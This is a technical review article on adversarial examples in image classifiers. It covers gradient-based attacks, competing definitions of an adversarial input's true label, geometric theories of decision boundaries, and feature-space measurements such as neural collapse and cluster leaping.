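# The feature-space geometry of adversarial examples and their true labels

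## Adversarial examples, features and the different meanings of "true label"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. Changing its pixel values by less than one percent of the available range made a neural network that had recognised the panda classify it as a gibbon.

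A person still sees a panda in the altered picture, but the numbers that represent it inside the network often resemble those of another class. This disagreement matters in practice because the main defence, adversarial training, trains a network on altered inputs, each of which needs a label.

### Budgets and attacks

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a real gibbon, so researchers cap the size of the change. They call this cap the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, and measure the change with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

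Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the label $y$ a low probability on input $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

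The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. This version is untargeted: any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class $t$ and lowers the loss for it instead:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

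Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The targeted version again uses a minus sign and replaces $y$ with $t$. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so a pixel value that always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) proposed targeting the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so that the model mistakes a dog for an airplane, for example, rather than for another breed of dog.

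The repeated steps make a large difference. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on one-step adversarial examples made from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 8 pixel steps, the network correctly classified 74.5% of one-step adversarial images but only 3.0% of images from an iterated attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack and budget are stated.

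PGD can also overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack can fail even if adversarial examples lie nearby. Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and one (Square Attack) queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two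 cases. They recommend it as a minimum test for a new defence, since attacks designed against a particular model may be stronger.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows how a change of 3% per pixel can reverse a decision. The model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "dog" while a negative one means "cat".

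The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, to the score, so the 3,072 changes together add about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change in the score is then zero, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The two perturbations are the same size in either norm, but the one aligned with the weights moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. It is enough to get a cat with a score of −0.5 classified as a dog, which a random perturbation would do only if its effect were almost 29 standard deviations above the mean.

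Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this to $n$ inputs with an average weight size $m$. The aligned change is $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$, while the random one grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and their experiments gave this some support. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. Training that kind of network with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

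They also attacked a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Displayed as an image, the perturbation looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7. A model's answer can therefore depend on a pattern that means nothing to people.

### Features, class means and the final layer

In a deep classifier, all layers but the last turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, the features of that input. The last layer is linear and computes a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each class $c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The feature space is the space in which $h$ lies, and the class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of $h$ over the examples of class $c$.

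*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues long after the network fits all its training data, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean. Choosing the class with the highest score is then nearly equivalent to choosing the class whose mean is nearest to $h$, which makes class means useful reference points.

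Since the last layer is linear, an attack can change the prediction from class $a$ to class $b$ only by moving the features $h$ across the flat boundary where the two scores are equal. The features need not move far and could stop just across the boundary, in a region where no ordinary example of either class lies. But Su and colleagues found that in networks given standard training (on unperturbed data only), perturbed examples "leap" to the vicinity of another class mean.

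### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. Parameters with almost no loss under this objective would resist every attack within the budget, since the maximum covers all of them. Real training falls well short of that. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attack.

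The loss in the formula compares the model's output on $x + \delta$ with $y$, the label of $x$. Nobody has labeled $x + \delta$ itself. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The copied label is normally a one-hot target, which gives one class probability 1 and every other class 0. The alternative is a soft target, which spreads the probability over several classes.

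### Four things called the label

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until a classifier predicts "dog". At least four things could be called the label of the perturbed image.

| Term | What determines it | For the perturbed cat |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | The label of the original photograph | Cat |
| Attack label | The wrong class that the model outputs, or the attacker's chosen target | Dog |
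| Oracle label | The judgement of people on the perturbed image itself, or a known data-generating rule | Cat, if the budget is small enough |
| True label distribution, $P(Y \mid x')$ | The probability of each class given the perturbed image | Unknown; perhaps 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog |

Before the attack, the annotator and the model both labeled the picture "cat", and anyone who looked at it would have agreed. The attack changes the model's answer by design. It cannot change the label inherited from the original image, which is only a record. Whether it changes what people see, or how likely each class is, depends on the image, the perturbation budget and the model under attack.

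Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images of this kind, with cats perturbed toward "dog" and dogs toward "cat". They limited the perturbations to 32/255, which is large enough to be visible on a screen but small enough, in their judgement, that a viewer with unlimited time would keep the original class. When they showed the images for about 63 milliseconds each, the perturbations influenced viewers' choices. The oracle label therefore depends on who looks and for how long. A perturbation can also make "dog" more probable without changing the oracle label, as in the table's purely illustrative figures of 0.9 and 0.1, where nine viewers in ten still say "cat".

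The definition of an adversarial example also depends on this choice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which compare the model's answer on the perturbed input $x'$ with its answer on $x$, with the true class of $x$, or with the true class of $x'$. All three agree if the model was right about $x$ and the perturbation preserves the true class, but not in general. Diochnos and colleagues preferred the true class of $x'$, because only that comparison guarantees that the model is wrong about $x'$. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out a practical obstacle: perturbed points usually come without labels of their own. Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks therefore measures agreement with the label inherited from $x$. If an attack really did turn the cat into a dog, a model that answered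 "dog" would be marked wrong. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, would not call such an image an adversarial example, since their definition requires a human-like ground truth to put $x$ and $x'$ in the same class.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers evidence that it is safe to assume the inherited label and the oracle label coincide. In four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, images of different classes are more than twice the usual attack budget apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, except for a few noisy examples, so an attack with an ordinary budget cannot turn one dataset image into another of a different class. On MNIST, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.737.

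Even when there is a gap between a dataset's classes, a label copied from the original image to a changed one can be wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to MNIST digits that alter the class a person would assign. At a budget of 0.3, less than half the smallest distance between classes, an automated search succeeded on 21% of the images it tried. At 0.4, changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. These budgets are roughly ten times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary photographs under ordinary attacks.

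*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) allows the oracle to be either a human decision-maker or the unknown function that relates inputs to labels. These two can conflict, and the conflict can be calculated in a toy problem from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022). The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with a high probability, say 0.9, and many weak features each equal $\alpha y$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. The paper treats the oracle as responding only to the strong feature.

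Suppose there are 1,000 weak features with $\alpha = 0.1$, and take a typical example of class +1 whose strong feature is +1. An attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.2, a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. The strong feature is unchanged, so the oracle label is still +1. But the weak features now average −0.1, as they do in class −1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of +1 are $\ln(0.9/0.1) + 2 \times 0.1 \times (-100)$, or about −17.8, which is a probability of roughly 2 in 100 million. The oracle label, which depends on the strong feature, is therefore the opposite of the more probable class under the rule that generated the data. The weak features are a simple case of non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. According to the paper, attacks on a standard model exploit the weak features, whereas attacks on a robust model exploit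 the strong one and so interfere with the oracle label.

There is no such rule for photographs. A perturbed photograph does not show a real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues remark that it is philosophically difficult to say what its real class would be. Mathematically, as Petersen and Zech point out, the distribution that produced the data covers natural images, and a perturbed image generally lies outside it. Any value for $P(Y \mid x')$ must therefore come from another source, such as a panel's votes or a second model's output, and will include that source's errors.

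Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) nevertheless argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the mismatch between this distribution and the inherited label has consequences, including robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training. If they are right, a one-hot "cat" is a slightly wrong target for the perturbed cat. But if the perturbation carries no evidence about the animal, "cat" is the correct target and the network has mapped the image to the wrong place in feature space. Both accounts are consistent with an adversarial example lying near the dog mean. Choosing between them requires knowing which of the four labels that position follows, and whether training on a different label makes a network more robust.

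## Geometric theories of where adversarial examples lie in input space

A classifier divides the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images into regions, one for each class. An adversarial example exists wherever the region of another class comes within the perturbation budget of an ordinary image. Geometric theories are attempts to explain why this happens near almost every image. Some are based on the number of dimensions, others on the fact that natural images fill only a thin part of the space.

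### Rare errors in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset, often called Adversarial Spheres, in which each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The radius determines the label, so the true class is always known. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they ran PGD on the sphere, rescaling the point after every step so that its radius, and therefore its true class, stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

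Errors can be both rare and near because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for $n = 500$. Suppose a network errs only on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. The edge of the cap is 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of just 0.104, so a typical point near the equator is only about that far from an error. A known geometric inequality states that a cap keeps errors of a given total area as far as possible from the average point. For any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

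$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $E$ is the set of errors and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, a model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to the maximum that the error rates allowed. Adversarial examples were not inevitable, however. With unlimited training data, one of the designs learned a boundary with no errors at all.

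The bound is much weaker for handwritten digits, which lack the symmetry of a sphere. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was 1.3. An error rate of about 1% would therefore be compatible with five times the robustness the network achieved.

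Other theorems do not require the classifier to make any errors. Shafahi and colleagues proved one for inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$. Suppose a classifier gives class $i$ less than half the volume of the cube. For a random example of that class, either the classifier already gets it wrong or another region lies within a distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

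Here $U_i$ is the maximum of the class's probability density. For a class spread evenly over the cube, $U_i = 1$, and the probability exceeds 99% at $\epsilon = 1$ for any $n$. That is a short distance in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, whose diagonal is about 55.

Real classes do not fill the cube evenly. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$, which puts $U_i$ at $e^{2458}$ or more. At that density, the theorem guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 28, which is half the diagonal of the cube and 16 times the length of the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 permits. The estimate is rough because it relies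 on about a hundred altered copies of each photograph, but the margin is very large. Tight confinement of the classes removes the proof that a classifier cannot be robust, but it does not make the classifier robust.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore ran experiments, scaling three image collections to four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 and training 192 networks, some with defences. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor ranging from about 6 to more than 20. But the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so the total $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Larger images are easier to attack relative to their size, but the effect is weaker than the theorem would suggest if its assumptions held, since the distance it gives does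 not grow with $n$. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the network design.

They also studied what it costs an attacker to choose the wrong class. If the region of every class fills at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, reaching a chosen region requires an extra distance of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

For ten regions of equal volume this is 0.86 in any number of dimensions, so for a fixed change per pixel value the relative increase shrinks toward zero as images grow. This theorem also assumes evenly spread classes. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance. The ratio fell steadily with resolution for photographs of food. For AI-generated pictures it fell at first and then rose to its highest value at 400 × 400. In practice, targeted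 attacks were possible between all pairs of classes. The label an attack produces therefore depends heavily on the attacker's choice of target, since moderately larger changes can give the same photograph many different labels.

### Directions that lead away from the data

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) modelled each class as a manifold, a smooth $k$-dimensional surface in a $d$-dimensional input space, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. They attributed adversarial examples to the codimension, $d - k$, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A curve in three-dimensional space has a codimension of 2. If photographs of cats formed a 20-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, its codimension would be 3,052.

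An attacker in this model may start from any point of the surface and move up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must therefore label every point correctly within a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the surface. The tube has all $d$ dimensions, and standard training provides no examples from most of it, so a classifier can label every point of the surface correctly and still mislabel points nearby.

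Adversarial training supplies some of the missing examples, from a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training point. For a flat sheet with $k = 2$ and training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, a bound in the paper implies that the balls fill at most a share $\pi/d$ of the tube. That is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. The share is small because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is near its outer edge, where a point is within $\epsilon$ of a training point only if that training point is almost directly below it.

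A classifier's behaviour in the remaining 99.9% depends on how it extends its labels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a classifier which copies the label of the nearest training point can be correct throughout the tube with far fewer examples than adversarial training needs, at least $2^{k/2}$ times fewer in one setting. Their model of adversarial training maximises this difference because it assumes correct labels inside the balls and allows any label outside them. Real networks also generalise beyond the balls, so the calculation gives a reason to expect gaps but doesn't estimate their size.

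*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed a specific shape for the decision boundary. If pictures of cats and guacamole lie at different places on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, a network could separate them with vertical walls. According to the model, training finds an easier solution. It first brings the boundary close to the entire sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary, downwards under the cats and upwards over the guacamole. Every picture ends up on the correct side, but all the space well above the sheet is classified as cat and all the space well below it as guacamole.

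In this model, an adversarial example is a short vertical move through a dent in the decision boundary. This would explain why perturbations are small and why they look like noise, since the move is almost perpendicular to the directions that lead to real images of the target class. On this account, adversarial training mostly deepens the dents. Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain how a network can learn from adversarial examples labeled with the attack's target class.

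The two phases are visible in their small synthetic problems, where the boundary can be drawn. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. For a closer test, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, using 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10 planes and cars. An attack confined to those dimensions had to move an image 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack did, while an attack that avoided them had to move it only 1% farther.

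A randomly oriented boundary would give nearly the same result. A gradient that points in a random direction has only $\sqrt{128/3072}$, or about a fifth, of its length inside the 128 dimensions, so an attack confined to them would have to travel about 4.9 times as far. The measured factor was 5.7 on ImageNet, where chance would give 6.5, and 3.6 on MNIST, where chance would give 7. The measurements support the simpler claim that most routes to the boundary lead off the data, but they give little support to the idea that training turns the boundary to lie along the sheet.

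Adversarial examples may lie close to ordinary inputs even in untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied networks with random weights and two output classes. They proved that, for a typical input $x$ with $d$ values, a step of length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ along the gradient changes the class with at least 95% probability. Their proof shows that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in magnitude, its gradient has length at least some constant $C$, and the gradient hardly changes within a distance of $2a/C$. A step of that length against the output's sign is therefore enough to reverse it. Since $\|x\|$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$, the required step stays about the same length as images get larger.

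The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much. It excludes the common ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. Training changes the weights, so the theorem does not describe a trained classifier. But the two classes of a random network have no meaning and their regions are still close together, so that closeness does not require meaningful classes. An earlier proof had established that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks, without giving a way to find them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, bases a general theory on the distinction between adversarial examples existing and being possible to find.

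In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances to the decision boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in trained networks. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, repeating this for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, so the regions of other classes are not just thin spikes that an attack happens to hit. However, the search covered only a small share of the 3,072 input dimensions.

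Adversarial training pushed the decision boundary away from the images and made it flatter. For most classes, it also made the mix of other classes nearby more even. The flattening counts against the dimpled manifold model, which predicts sharper turns around deeper dents, but does not refute it. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature only at selected crossing points, which may not be where the boundary turns most sharply.

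### Perceptual manifolds

These measurements start from a test image and look for the nearest boundary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked instead how widely a class extends across the whole input space. They defined the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with a confidence above 0.9:

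$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

The inputs need not look like any recognizable object. To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues started with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the log-probability of the class. They clipped each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 and stopped once the confidence passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class.

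They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. The covariance matrix of the samples has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, which give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If ten directions have the same variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio. For example, one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred with a variance of 1 give a ratio of only about 4.

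For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, showed the same contrast. At its full input size of 150,528 values, its ratio was above 135,000 both for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that adversarial examples exist because the set for "cat" fills so much of the space that every picture of a dog is close to it.

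The participation ratio of 3,060 measures how the samples are spread, not the strict dimension of the set. Any set of inputs on which a continuous network's confidence exceeds a threshold has the full 3,072 dimensions, however thin it is in some of them. The samples also begin as noise, which spreads evenly in every direction, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The search therefore left the spread of the standard network's samples almost unchanged. This shows that a small change to almost any noise image makes the network classify it as a cat with high confidence, but it does not measure the volume of the set.

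Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. As they expected, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, although they weren't trained to lower this ratio. The average in the most robust networks was about 250, still roughly 25 times the value for natural images, but some classes had lower ratios. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratios for horse, dog and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and a person could recognise the animal in some samples from these classes. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 and none of the samples were recognisable.

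The second prediction was that inputs would be farther from a perceptual manifold with fewer dimensions. The squared distance from random noise was about 600 for the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for the highest. The method accounts for part of this relationship, since samples that have moved only slightly still resemble the noise they started from. The fixed confidence threshold also contributes. Robust networks usually give a correctly classified test image a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so a typical photograph of a cat is outside their own set for "cat", and an attack can succeed without entering the set of any other class. Distances from natural images of other classes, which are a more relevant check, were slightly shorter than those from noise and varied across networks in the same way.

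A toy model shows why a set with more dimensions should be closer. It replaces the perceptual manifold by an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

The first term covers the $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the variance of the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the term is 3,052/6, or about 509, close to the expected squared distance of 512 between two random points. With $d = 3{,}060$, it is 12/6, or 2.

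The second term, which covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, is less accurate. It approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere whose radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the semi-axes. Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes evenly from 6 to 30, which makes $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ about 19.3. At full dimension the formula then gives about 11, but the paper reports about 50. Projecting a typical point exactly onto such an ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported value is sound and the error comes from the spherical approximation. The distance still falls by a factor of ten between low and full dimension. However, a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, far less than 50. The toy model therefore explains the direction of the trend but would not by itself predict adversarial examples at the usual budget.

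The correlation across 18 networks also doesn't establish that a lower dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training could reduce the spread of a class and make a network robust through some common mechanism, in which case training a network directly for a low participation ratio might not make it robust. Salvatore and colleagues suggest lowering the dimension as a goal for new training methods, which would test whether doing so improves robustness.

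### Nearness and the true class

All these theories take the true class as given. In Adversarial Spheres, the radius determines it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assign every point in the tube the class of the surface it surrounds, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that a small perturbation almost never changes the class. These assumptions are reasonable for small perturbations, but measuring an image's distance to the decision boundary can't test them, because that distance depends only on the classifier.

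A geometric theory can show that the decision boundary is near an input, but the correct label for the perturbed input depends on the rule behind the data. That rule is known for both the spheres and the earlier toy problem with strong and weak features. When an attack moves a point just across the boundary, the original label is still correct on the spheres, but the other class is more probable in the toy problem.

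## Measurements of adversarial examples in the feature space of standard networks

A perturbation of 8/255 moves an image only slightly in input space, but a network's layers can amplify it into a large change in the features. Researchers can measure this change directly because they can read every activation. The clearest measurements come from networks trained until their features form an almost perfectly regular pattern, because any departure from that pattern is easy to see.

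### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It has four parts. Two were mentioned above, namely the tight clustering of each class around its mean $\mu_c$ and the agreement between the highest score and the nearest class mean. In the third, the centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$, where $\mu_G$ is the average of all the class means, become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, which is as wide as possible. In the fourth, each weight vector $w_c$ of the final layer comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of its class.

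The means are then the corners (vertices) of a regular simplex. For three classes this is an equilateral triangle, and for four a regular tetrahedron. The angle $\theta$ between two centred means follows from the fact that all $C$ of them add up to zero. If each has length 1, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, so

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is 96.4°. For 100 classes, the angle is 90.6°. A simplex with $C$ corners needs $C-1$ dimensions, so *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) limits the number of classes to at most the number of feature dimensions plus one. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 feature dimensions, far more than the 99 needed for 100 classes.

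Many trained networks show the pattern only partly. Full collapse requires training long past zero error, although *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend is visible earlier, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training pipelines do not enforce it. The pattern also describes training images, and Su and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way.

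### Where the perturbed images land

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs. They attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, recomputing the perturbations at each stage of training, and checked the perturbed images for the same four signs of collapse. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each pixel value. Because of the limit on the attack, this noise is on average at least as long as the adversarial perturbation.

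The curves for noisy images were hard to tell apart from those for clean images, but PGD reduced the accuracy from 100% to zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by the label of the original image, putting all the perturbed cats together, the features neither clustered nor formed a simplex. An untargeted attack may make the network classify some cats as dogs and others as frogs, so the average of the whole group describes none of them well.

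The images showed structure again when grouped by attack label. The groups were now unequal in size, which rules out the usual measures of neural collapse, so Su and colleagues compared the directions of the group means instead. The mean of the images that the network wrongly classified as dogs pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the real dogs, and the other classes showed the same pattern. They call this "cluster leaping". For scale, they compare an angle of 0.2 radians (11.4°) with the 96.4° between the means of different classes.

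Suppose that every mean has length 1 and that a group of perturbed cats has a mean 0.2 radians, or about 11.5°, from the dog mean. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the group mean is 0.20 from the dog mean. The cat and dog means are 96.4° apart, which is a distance of 1.49. The group mean is therefore at least 96.4° − 11.5°, or about 85°, from the cat mean, which is a distance of at least 1.35. If the attack had stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary by the shortest route, the features would be halfway between the cat and dog means, at 48.2° from each.

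In practice the group means varied in length. If the vector in this example were half as long, it would be 0.5 from the dog mean and at least 1.1 from the cat mean. If it were twice its original length, the distances would be 1.0 and at least 2.2. Direction alone determines which of two equally long means is nearer, but the distances also depend on length.

To even out the groups, Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that pushed images from each class toward the next class in the list, and images from the last class toward the first. All the attacks succeeded. The group means now formed nearly equal angles and lined up with the weight vectors of the target classes, but their lengths still differed. Su and colleagues write in their introduction that the perturbed points land almost exactly at the target's mean. The measurements support this for the average direction of a group, but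 individual examples did not cluster tightly around their group means. These results are for standard training; in adversarially trained networks, the perturbed training images stay with their original class.

### The shift from layer to layer

The features in the early layers still reflect the original class. Su and colleagues computed class means from unperturbed images at each layer and assigned each perturbed image to the class with the nearest mean. With early-layer features, this classifier was right about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10, for both training and test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Clustering in these layers was also about as strong for perturbed images as for clean ones, and its strength differed between them only in later layers.

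PGD optimised the perturbations against the network's final output, not against a classifier built on an early layer, so the 40% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attack aimed at the early class means would probably fool that classifier more often. Still, the result shows that most of the damage occurs in the later layers.

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, tracked the shift from the original class to the wrong class in three smaller networks: a fully connected and a convolutional one for MNIST, and a deeper convolutional one for CIFAR-10. In every hidden layer, they found each adversarial example's nearest neighbours among training examples of the two classes and computed the share from the original class. With PGD, that share was usually high in the first layers. In the fully connected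 network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all the neighbours belonged to the wrong class after several layers, while in the MNIST convolutional network the neighbours switched to the wrong class only at the end.

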